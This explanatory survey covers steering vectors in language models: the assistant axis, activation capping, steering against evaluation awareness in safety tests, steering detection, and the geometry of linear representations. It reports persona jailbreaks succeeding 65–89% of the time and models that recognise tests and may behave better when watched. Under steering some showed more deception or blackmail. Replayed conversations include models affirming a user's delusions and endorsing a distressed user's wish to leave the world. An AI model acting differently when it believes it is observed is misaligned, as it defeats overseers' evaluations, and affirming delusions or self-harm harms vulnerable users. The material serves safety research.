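Steering away from the assistant end of the axis changed who the model claimed to be. When Qwen was given the role of an economist and asked where it came from, the unsteered model replied that Alibaba had developed it, while the steered model claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made models more resistant to jailbreaks that ask for a harmful persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time.

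Part of the axis seems to exist before assistant training. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to base models, which had only learned to predict text, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants.

To study long conversations, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user for up to 15 turns. The models being studied stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

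Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, though the change appears less gradual than the name implies. In their regression, the user's latest message predicted the position of the model's next answer fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), so the position depended more on what the user had just written than on where the model had been before. In one conversation, Qwen started as an insider-trading broker and returned to the assistant range after enough requests for practical explanations.

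Distance from the assistant persona is also only a rough predictor of harmful answers. Its correlation with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

### Activation capping

Constantly pushing a model towards the assistant could damage its other abilities. Activation capping changes an activation only when its position on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

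h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5. The activation (5, 5) has a dot product of 7 with v, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The activation (1, 2) has a dot product of 2.2, so the minimum is −2.8. Capping adds 2.8v and gives (2.68, 4.24), whose dot product with v is exactly 5. Despite its name, capping keeps the dot product from falling below τ. It resembles the selective methods that Herbster and colleagues tested, except that it moves an activation only as far as the boundary.

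The best settings capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of the model. Capping only one layer was not enough. These settings reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, a summary for general readers, puts the reduction at roughly 50%.

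A 60% reduction from the original success rates of 65% to 89% would still let about 26% to 35% of jailbreak attempts succeed. Lu and colleagues also picked the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures may slightly overstate how well the method works.

Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections they had recorded, which was about the average projection for ordinary answers. A large share of normal answers would therefore probably fall somewhat below the threshold and be pushed up slightly, which makes it stricter than the term "normal range" implies. The benchmark scores suggest that these small pushes do little harm.

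Lu and colleagues replayed several troubling conversations with capping switched on, keeping the user messages the same. In one, Qwen had originally told a user with growing delusions about AI consciousness that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but the capped reply hedged. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but the capped reply identified the messages as signs of serious distress. Language models played most of the users. The paper also has no fine-tuned model for comparison, so the results don't establish whether capping works better than training on similar conversations.

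### Hiding the test from the model

Developers want to know how a model behaves when it doesn't recognize that it's being tested, but this is getting harder to find out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, released in November 2026, flagged possible evaluations more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

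Developers can use steering to test whether a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated affects its behaviour. They find a direction that represents "this is an evaluation", steer against it, and repeat the safety tests. If the model had behaved well only because it recognised a test, its behaviour should get worse.

Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes the model and its safety tests, covers both honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave, and longer conversations with an automated auditor. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's researchers had found that the model became more aware of evaluations during its later training. They steered with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features related to evaluation, and with vectors made by contrasting statements that a scenario was fictional with statements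 that it was real. The model then less often mentioned being tested.

However, a model can represent information that doesn't appear in its output. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* discusses evidence that this later model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Anthropic repeated the steering test on Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz agreed that evaluation awareness wasn't yet distorting the results much, but expected later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

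The effect was again small in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. In Claude Opus 4.7, the same three contrastive vectors increased deception more than they had in earlier models. Anthropic also used steering to study destructive actions in Mythos Preview, and found that amplifying vectors for negative emotions reduced them, though this probably doesn't make it a sensible setting for a product.

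Nobody knows how an ordinary model would behave if it truly believed it was deployed, so researchers have nothing to compare the steered behaviour with. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment, so they knew how it should behave when deployed. Steering against evaluation awareness made it act as if it were deployed. This shows that the method can work, at least for a harmless habit that researchers had deliberately trained into the model.

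*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) used linear probes to find test awareness in several open reasoning models, then steered it up and down. This changed safety behaviour significantly, but in different ways in different models, so the effect in one model can't be assumed to hold in another.

### Why the test needs control vectors

If steering against evaluation awareness raises a model's rate of blackmail from 10% to 25%, the model may have behaved better when it detected signs of a test. But any large vector can disrupt a model, and that disruption may also make blackmail more likely. To separate these explanations, testers need to compare the result with the effects of other vectors of the same length. If 19 control vectors give rates between 5% and 27%, disruption alone could explain the 25%. If all 19 give rates below 15%, the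 result is much harder to dismiss, because a steering vector with no special effect would have the highest rate of the 20 only 5% of the time.

A random direction can be a weak control for a steering vector because it is nearly perpendicular to most directions the model uses, so it may have little effect on later layers. A vector made from two sentences about an unrelated topic is a stronger control because it comes from real activations and represents real content.

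Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open model from China, using a scenario in which a model can resort to blackmail. According to a summary on gentic.news, the unrelated control vectors changed the blackmail rate about as much as the evaluation vectors did. If this secondhand summary is right, the changes on GLM-5 provide little evidence about evaluation awareness, and a rise in bad behaviour is hard to interpret without such controls. The changes don't refute Anthropic's results on Claude, which is a different model.

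Even if steering had a clearly larger effect than the controls, the cause would remain somewhat uncertain. One of the SAE features in the Sonnet 4.5 test was labelled "AI safety". Suppressing it might worsen a model's behaviour by making it think nobody is testing it, or by directly weakening its concern for safety.

### Can models detect steering?

These tests also assume that the model doesn't notice the steering. A model that did might conclude that it was being tested after all and behave accordingly. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested whether models can learn to detect an added vector.

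They fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on 500 concepts. In half of the detection examples, they added a concept's vector to the activation of the last prompt token, about two thirds of the way through the model, and trained the model to report the concept. The other examples had no vector, a random one, or a prompt that suggested the wrong concept. The table shows the results on 121 new concepts:

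| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported steering when there was none, but the exact rates are less stable than they look in the table. Llama 3 8B detected 88% of vectors at nearly the same depth in a separate comparison of layers, and Gemma gave false alarms 4% to 6% of the time in a comparison of token positions.

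Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain detection with a standard result from statistics. If activations vary around their usual value with covariance Σ, how easily an ideal detector can spot αv depends on

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another. Adding a vector of length one at strength α gives a signal-to-noise ratio of α/10 along the first axis and α along the second, so a vector along the first axis needs ten times the strength to be equally detectable. The formula predicts that detection rises fairly suddenly with strength, as it did in Gemma, which detected no vectors at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

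The trained models had learned to detect particular directions rather than any unusual vector. Gemma rejected random vectors of the same length 94% of the time. It detected vectors from logistic regression, which had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the training vectors, 91% of the time. It detected vectors from principal component analysis, which had a cosine similarity of 0.29, only 1% of the time.

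The shifts caused by different concepts gradually rotated towards one shared direction as they passed through Gemma's layers. Their average cosine similarity with that direction rose from about 0.2 at the layer where the vector was added to 0.75 at the last layer. A single linear map plus a constant could predict much of this rotation. Adding the predicted shift at the last layer made Gemma report being steered about as often as ordinary steering did, but adding the original vector there did not.

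Detecting the vector didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the detection-trained versions gave the chosen wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. Part of this gap arose because strong steering made the originals incoherent, and incoherent answers didn't count as the chosen wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent.

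Detection training did other damage. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1%. Gemma's score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, though applying the LoRA change at 90% strength raised it to 33.2% with no loss of detection.

This suggests that future models might learn to detect steering in tests like Anthropic's. The original models almost never reported steering, and developers have no reason to train a production model this way. But in 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that production Claude models could sometimes detect injected concepts without special training, though not reliably. *Avoiding Steering Awareness by Optimizing Steering* points out that a model can detect an intervention without changing its behaviour in response, but a tester can't easily tell whether its behaviour changed for that reason.

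Unrelated vectors are useful as controls here as well. If a model behaves better only because it detects the steering, controls that are equally easy to detect should have the same effect.

### From tests to products

Except for Lu and colleagues' test on base models, this work used models already fine-tuned into assistants. Lu and colleagues call using capping in products an open challenge, and suggest preventative steering during training as another route. Anthropic offers a capped model only in a research demonstration, where visitors can compare it with the ordinary version. People who run open models themselves have had more freedom to use steering. Since 2024 they have been able to use the popular program llama.cpp to load steering vectors, known there as control vectors.

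None of these examples is of a major provider replacing fine-tuning with steering. Their absence is weak evidence about whether steering would work in a product, because companies disclose little about how they run their models. A company could have tried steering and dropped it, or could be using it without saying so. Customers would have trouble telling, since a fixed vector applied to every token can be stored as an ordinary bias. Even where steering works about as well, companies have a practical reason to prefer fine-tuning, because they already have the data, staff and software for it, and the result runs like any other model.

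## Whether a steering vector that works identifies a concept

When Anthropic steers a model against the thought "this is an evaluation", the test is informative only if the vector represents that thought. People usually cite the linear representation hypothesis to justify reading vectors as concepts. The weak form of the hypothesis is that some concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space, and the strong form is that nearly all do. One vector that works can support the weak form for one concept, but the strong form also requires failures to be rare.

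Even the weak form is ambiguous. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found people using it in three senses. It can mean that word pairs with the same contrast, such as king and queen or man and woman, differ by parallel vectors; that a linear probe can read the concept from an activation; or that adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. Each sense could involve a different direction, so Park and colleagues worked out how the directions are related.

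### Reading a concept and writing it

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays the same. They specify it by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, so king/queen and man/woman both belong to the concept male⇒female. Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can vary independently. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because a word can't be changed into French and Russian at the same time.

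The analysis concerns the end of the model, where the final activation h meets the unembedding vectors u. Suppose the difference between a pair's unembedding vectors always points in the same direction g. Then

log p(queen) − log p(king) = h·(u_queen − u_king) = a(h·g)

where a is a positive number that depends on the pair. The direction g therefore works as a probe, since h·g shows which way the model leans on gender whichever pair is at stake. It also avoids a weakness of fitted probes. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe fitted to real text could learn to treat signs of French as signs of maleness, while g would not.

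Writing a concept takes a different vector from reading it. To change gender but not language, one has to add a vector whose dot product is positive with the gender direction and zero with the language direction. Suppose these directions are (2, 1) for gender and (2, −1) for language. Adding (2, 1) raises the gender reading by 5 but also the language reading by 3. Adding (1, 2) raises the gender reading by 4 and does not change the language reading. This difference between the best vector for reading gender, (2, 1), and the best one for writing it, (1, 2), may help explain why AxBench ranked methods so differently for detection and steering.

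### The causal inner product

The ordinary cosine between (2, 1) and (2, −1) is 3/5 = 0.6, which suggests that gender and language are related. But the model's outputs don't determine this number. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every unembedding vector u with Au, and replace every final activation h with A⁻ᵀh, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse. Then

(A⁻ᵀh)·(Au) = h·u

so every token keeps its score. For example, let A halve the first number of each unembedding vector, which means that the first number of each activation doubles. The gender and language directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine drops from 0.6 to 0. Nothing the model writes has changed.

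The final normalisation in LLaMA-2 7B multiplies each number by its own learned scale. A developer could double one scale and halve the matching entry of every unembedding vector, which would change the cosines between those vectors but leave the model's outputs identical. The training objective depends only on the outputs, so both versions have the same loss.

Park and colleagues therefore choose a way of measuring angles that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. They call it a causal inner product, and their version is

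⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀ Cov⁻¹ u′

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. The formula rests on an assumption about words drawn at random from the vocabulary: knowing whether such a word is French tells you almost nothing about whether it is feminine in meaning.

Suppose Cov is diag(4, 1), meaning that the first number varies with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 1. For gender and language, the causal inner product is

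(2 × 2)/4 + (1 × −1)/1 = 0

so the two are now perpendicular. Multiplying the gender direction by Cov⁻¹ gives (0.5, 1), which points the same way as (1, 2), the vector for writing gender. Park and colleagues prove that this holds in general: a causal inner product converts the direction for reading a concept into the direction for writing it. The formula is still partly a choice, however. Making separable concepts perpendicular leaves d numbers undetermined, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for fixing them, so they use the simplest option.

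### How well the theory fits real models

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2 7B, using 4 to 63 word pairs for each. Most came from a standard set of analogies, and others were translations between languages. For 26 of the concepts, each pair's vector difference lined up with the average difference of the other pairs much better than random word pairs' differences did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". The French⇒Spanish direction, computed only from word pairs, also distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male⇒female direction did not.

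They then added concept vectors to the final activation. After "Long live the", the model's most probable next word was "king". Adding the male⇒female vector at strength 0.2 changed it to "queen". Across 15 such openings, the vector did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king".

Under the causal inner product, most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and multiplying by Cov⁻¹ evens out the differences that would make them less perpendicular. The concepts that appeared related are not conclusive evidence either. English⇒French and French⇒German had a high inner product,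 but both involve French words. Even if E, F and G are unrelated perpendicular vectors of equal length, F − E and G − F have a cosine of −0.5 because they share F.

The king-to-queen experiment adds little to the case for the inner product. No layers follow the final activation, so adding Cov⁻¹g changes the log-odds of "King" against "king" by the causal inner product of g with the difference between those two words' vectors. The experiment therefore measures that inner product again, and the change is the same for all 15 openings. The best evidence is the agreement between word pairs, which the algebra does not guarantee. That agreement holds for any choice of A, because A keeps parallel vectors parallel.

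Ordinary cosine similarity worked fairly well on LLaMA-2, where most separable concepts were already nearly perpendicular. It failed on Gemma-2B, where the causal inner product still worked. Park and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-2's initialization or training may have spread its unembedding vectors evenly, while Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

The larger difficulty for alignment is that few interesting concepts come in word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pair, and that one pair can illustrate several concepts. The method also needs single-token words, which for most models make up less than 1% of the entries in a large multilingual dictionary, according to *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024). *A Survey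 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the pairs don't naturally cover SAE features like the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without a natural contrast, such as whether a text is about an animal. The 2023 paper also leaves out middle layers, where most steering happens.

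### What a cosine can tell you

A steering vector and a probe's weights are both lists of d numbers, so researchers often compare them by cosine or substitute one for the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why this requires an extra assumption. If every activation h becomes Ah, a steering vector v must become Av to have the same effect, while probe weights w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same reading. Suppose v and w are both (1, 1), and the first number of every activation doubles. The steering vector becomes (2, 1) and the probe weights become (0.5, 1). Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.8, although the steering effect and the probe's reading are unchanged.

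Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that remain true under different changes of coordinates. Any invertible linear change preserves the number of independent directions in a set of activations. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, and rescaling changes lengths. Saying that two behaviours have "similar" vectors is therefore a stronger claim than saying that each behaviour has a vector.

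How much this matters depends on where in the model the vectors come from. In the residual stream of a model like Llama, normalisation depends on an activation's length, so stretching one coordinate would change what the next block computes. Rotations change neither the outputs nor the cosines. Cosines between steering vectors are therefore safer to interpret at a middle layer than at the output. Inside an attention head, many more transformations preserve the outputs. One can multiply the queries by almost any invertible matrix and the keys by its transposed inverse without changing any matching score, so cosines between keys describe only one particular set of weights.

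One could reply that training produced these weights and no others, so their geometry is a fact about the model people actually use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they want researchers to show that the geometry recurs across training runs before drawing conclusions beyond a single run.

Recommendation systems have the same problem. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models that give each user and each item a vector and predict the user's choices from dot products. One common way to prevent overfitting penalises only the products of the two sets of vectors. Doubling a coordinate for users and halving it for items then changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, but it does change the cosine between two items. One extreme rescaling made the cosine between any two different items zero. Another common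 method penalises the two sets separately, which fixes the scale and makes the cosines unique, though not necessarily good measures of meaning.

Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five groups. Reasonable rescalings of the same trained model gave vastly different similarities between items. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

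The first thing to check about text embeddings used in search is how the encoder (the model that turns text into vectors) was trained. If its training objective used cosines, stretching a coordinate would have changed the loss, so the rescaling argument doesn't apply. Steck and colleagues recommend training with cosines as one remedy. The risk is greater when someone ranks documents by cosine using vectors from a model trained for another purpose, such as a chat model's activations.

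Cosines can also be biased in a consistent direction. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) that cosines between BERT embeddings understate the similarity of frequent words, compared with human judgements. In other cases, a component shared by all the vectors hides their differences. The vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) are opposites, but adding (5, 0) to both raises their cosine from −1 to 0.92. A score of 0.8 from one encoder may therefore not mean the same as 0.8 from another. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check for whether cosine is reliable for a given encoder. Cosine search can still work despite these problems, and a developer can test it on queries with known answers.

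### Many vectors with the same effect

Fixing the coordinates still leaves the question of whether a steering vector's effects determine the vector. For a small change, the later layers respond roughly linearly, so steering changes the output scores by about

αJv

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each output score changes with each number in the activation. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then J(v + n) = Jv, and adding n to the steering vector has no effect on the output. Suppose J = [1, 0, 0], so that only the first number matters. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0) then act alike, although their cosine is only 0.32. Even (1, 3, 0) and (1, −3, 0) act alike, and their cosine is −0.8.

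Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, formalize this as a theorem. Within the linear approximation, when J has rank below d, infinitely many vectors in different directions have the same effect as v. They add a vector that has no effect to v rather than replacing v, so their result is compatible with the reinforcement learning experiments in which vectors forced to be perpendicular to a trained one did worse.

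The theorem leaves a gap because J depends on the prompt. Suppose a second prompt has J = [0, 1, 0]. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0) act alike on the first prompt, but on the second they change the output by 0 and 3. Now only the third number can vary without affecting the output on either prompt. Two vectors are equivalent everywhere only if their difference has no effect on any prompt, and the theorem doesn't show that a real model has any such difference. A language model has far more output scores than numbers in an activation, so J could have full rank even on a single prompt.

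Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore rely on experiments. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B at a middle layer towards five traits: formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each vector v as a difference in means over 50 pairs of prompts, and had separate classifiers score the answers. They then steered again with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, and a common convention treats anything below 0.2 as negligible.

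Vectors from two extraction methods also had similar effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the difference in means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The scores would also match if neither vector had much effect, so each one needs comparing with the unsteered model. Agreement was worse in a test with several kinds of prompt, where adding the perpendicular vector made a difference of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute that difference to noisy classifiers.

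However, adding the perpendicular vector did change the scores for individual tokens, so it was not inert. A perpendicular vector of the same length as v changed them 54% to 84% as much as v itself had on Llama, and 85% to 105% as much on Qwen. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this change was smaller than the change from swapping v for a random vector. But swapping removes the effect of v and adds the effect of the random vector, so the ratio between the two changes would be about 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 even if the model responded equally to all directions. The five ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

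Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how many directions are inert has a similar weakness. They counted the directions along which activations vary over 200 prompts, found between 57 and 139, and treated the rest as inert. But steering along a direction may have a large effect even if activations never vary along it on ordinary text. If they recorded one activation per prompt, the count also could not have exceeded 199 for any model. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions they treated as inert are the ones J ignores.

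The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the theorem does. A trait score is a single number and, like J = [1, 0, 0], is insensitive to almost every direction. Many vectors can raise a formality score equally while changing the text in different ways. This undermines the common inference that a vector that makes answers more formal is the model's representation of formality. Comparing more of the output would distinguish many of these vectors.

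### Do vectors track concepts or answers?

A vector could also be well determined but represent something other than its label. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that vectors for correctness, safety or social bias in question answering actually track how probable the model finds each answer. They group together all the texts that end in the same answer, such as every worked solution that arrives at 42, and call the group an answer basin. Its mass m is the total probability of those texts. Their central claim is that there is one direction w, shared across questions, such that

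w·(h_a − h_b) > 0 whenever m(a) > m(b)

where h_a is the average activation at the end of answer a. Correct answers usually have more mass than wrong ones, so a vector computed from correct and wrong answers would point roughly along w without representing correctness.

Questions where the model favours a wrong answer can distinguish the two explanations. Yu and colleagues trained separate correctness probes on two sets of questions for each of four Qwen and Gemma models. The correct answer had much more probability mass than the wrong one in the first set, and much less in the second. The labels had the same meaning in both sets. On new questions, they compared the probes with a baseline that picks the answer whose text has the highest average log-probability. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, probes trained on the first set beat the baseline, and probes trained on the second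 did worse than it.

They also trained probes that never saw a correct answer. The training pairs contained two wrong answers each, and the probe learned which had more mass. The table shows how often these probes picked the correct answer to school science questions from ARC Challenge:

| Model | Baseline | Probe trained only on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% |
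| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% |

Yu and colleagues measured mass from the model's preferences among option letters, so a perfect probe for mass would do as well as the model on multiple choice. That performance may simply be better than the baseline, so the gap between the columns doesn't mean that the probes have information the model lacks. More importantly, a probe can look like a correctness probe even if its labels contain no information about correctness.

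Yu and colleagues tested steering only on Gemma-3-4B. They subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, then added the resulting vector to the model's activations on two sets of questions about social bias and safety. The answer that already had more mass gained more, even when it was wrong, so the "correctness" vector seems to have strengthened whichever answer was ahead. If this happens more widely, it could explain some of the cases where steering has the opposite of its intended effect, though nobody has tested this on the datasets where Tan and colleagues found such cases.

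These results fit another explanation just as well. A model might have a direction for "this answer is true" but represent the wrong answer as true on some questions. It would normally give the most probability to the answer it represents as true, so that direction would also follow probability mass and favour the wrong answer on questions the model gets wrong. Distinguishing the two explanations requires cases where the most probable answer is one the model represents as false, such as a story with a lying character or an instruction to give wrong answers. If the vector favoured the false answer in these cases, Yu and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger.

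The hypothesis also has a limited scope. Most of the experiments gave the model a fixed set of options, because it is hard to decide which free-form texts give the same answer. The hypothesis has little bearing on vectors for topics, languages or writing styles, where the model isn't choosing between answers.

### Evidence that could single out a direction

Transfer is probably the best reply to the non-identifiability argument. Each new prompt has its own J, so adding prompts leaves fewer directions that have no effect on any of them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a "truth direction" that Marks and Tegmark found in 2023, along which a simple probe could tell true statements from false ones across many topics and datasets. Steering can transfer too. Herbster and colleagues found that their honesty vector worked outside the setting it came from. Transfer to another language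 would rule out explanations that depend on particular English words.

However, transfer is weak evidence against the answer-basin hypothesis, because a model assigns probabilities to answers on every topic and in every language. A vector for probability could therefore transfer as widely as a vector for truth. Yu and colleagues' directions also worked on questions they hadn't been trained on.

Another reply is that independent methods sometimes find the same direction. If a probe, a difference in means and a trained vector all agree, each is less likely to be an accident of its method. The evidence so far is mixed. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiments, logistic regression gave directions close to the training vectors, but principal components did not. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the methods share data, since they can all pick up the same confusion between correctness and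 probability.

*Beyond the Black Box* reports an "all-or-none" theorem: under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in every model with the same output distribution or in none. This addresses the worry that linear structure might be an accident of coordinates, but it concerns only whether such structure exists and doesn't help to choose between v and v + n.

Choosing between them requires another rule, such as preferring the shortest vector with a given effect, which would pick (1, 0, 0) over (1, 3, 0). In the linear case, plain gradient descent starting from zero finds the shortest vector, because each step is a combination of J's rows and so adds no component that J maps to zero. A difference in means can include such components, because it contains every difference between the two sets of texts, whether or not later layers respond to it. But which vector is shortest depends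 on how one measures length, so this rule still requires choosing an inner product.

SAEs rely on sparsity to select feature directions. An SAE's sum of features can be written as Wx, where the columns of W are the feature directions and x holds their coefficients. Without further constraints, one could replace W with WB and x with B⁻¹x for any invertible matrix B and get the same activation. A penalty on the total size of the entries in x removes most of this freedom. For example, the total for the activation (1, 0) is 1 if the features lie along the two axes, but 1.41 if they lie along the diagonals, because it then needs both features with coefficients of 0.71. Yao and colleagues note that the only replacements that leave such a penalty unchanged are reordering the features and flipping their signs.

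That makes sparse directions easier to identify, but it doesn't show that the model uses them. The penalty is based on a guess that models build each activation from a few features, and training with it would produce a dictionary of features even if the guess were wrong. Venkatesh and Kurapath didn't test whether assuming sparsity, or assuming that concepts vary independently, could recover a unique steering vector.

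### What a working vector establishes

A successful intervention shows that adding a particular vector at a particular layer changes the model's behaviour, at least for the strengths and kinds of prompts tested. That may be all a developer needs to control the model.

Even if a steering vector works, the model may not use the same direction when nobody is steering it. Projecting the direction out gives some evidence on this. When Arditi and colleagues removed a direction, models stopped refusing harmful requests. However, Yao and colleagues point out that adding a vector and projecting it out test different claims, because only the first depends on the vector's length. The concept's representation might also be curved, in which case a straight vector could work over a short distance without capturing the whole representation.

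For Anthropic's tests of evaluation awareness, whether the steering vector is labelled correctly matters more than whether it is unique. The result would still hold if the vector contained an extra component that had no effect, but not if the vector mostly represented caution or whichever action the model already favoured. Vectors built to represent caution or the favoured action would therefore be better controls than random vectors or vectors for unrelated topics.

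## Experiments on curved and context-dependent representations

The best-known curved representation is that of the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that some language models represent the days in order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. They also replaced a model's representation of the day with a point on the circle to test whether the model uses the circle when it answers.

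A straight line between two days leaves the circle. The seven days are spaced 51.4 degrees apart, so Monday and Thursday are 154.3 degrees apart. If the radius is 1, the midpoint of the line between them is cos(77.1°) ≈ 0.22 from the centre. The days nearest to that midpoint, Tuesday and Wednesday, are 0.81 away from it, while a path along the arc from Monday to Thursday passes through both.

The circle also means that no fixed vector can shift every day to the next one. Put Monday at (1, 0), so that Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and the step between them is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this step to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is further from Friday than Thursday was. Averaging all seven steps doesn't help, because they go once around the circle and add up to zero. A difference in means would therefore be zero, even though the model represents the days clearly. Rotating the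 plane by 51.4 degrees does move every day to the next one, and a rotation is a linear map, so a low-rank weight change could do it.

### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether steering works better when it follows such a curve. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four sets of short questions, about weekdays, months, letters and ages. The weekday set has 49 questions, such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

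They fitted the curve for weekdays in three steps:

1. Record the activation at the last token of each question, at layer 28 of 32, and keep the 64 directions along which the activations vary most.
2. Average the activations of all questions that have the same answer, which gives one point for each day.
3. Draw a smooth closed curve, called a cubic spline, that passes exactly through the seven points.

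They then fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. Taking their square roots makes ordinary distance a sensible way to compare two outputs. The rest of the procedure is much the same.

Distances along the activation curve agreed closely with distances along the output curve, so two days that were far apart on one were usually far apart on the other. Straight-line distances between activations agreed less well, especially for ages.

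To compare ways of steering, Wurgaft and colleagues moved from one value to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. At each step they overwrote the activation in 16 prompts and recorded the output. They scored how far an output p was from the nearest point q on the output curve by

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

and added up the scores over the 50 steps. The score is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

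| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Path score, along the curve | Path score, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved path stayed about 2.8 times closer to normal outputs on average than the straight path did. Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday along the curved path, but it jumped between non-neighbouring days along the straight one. Near the midpoint of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single answer.

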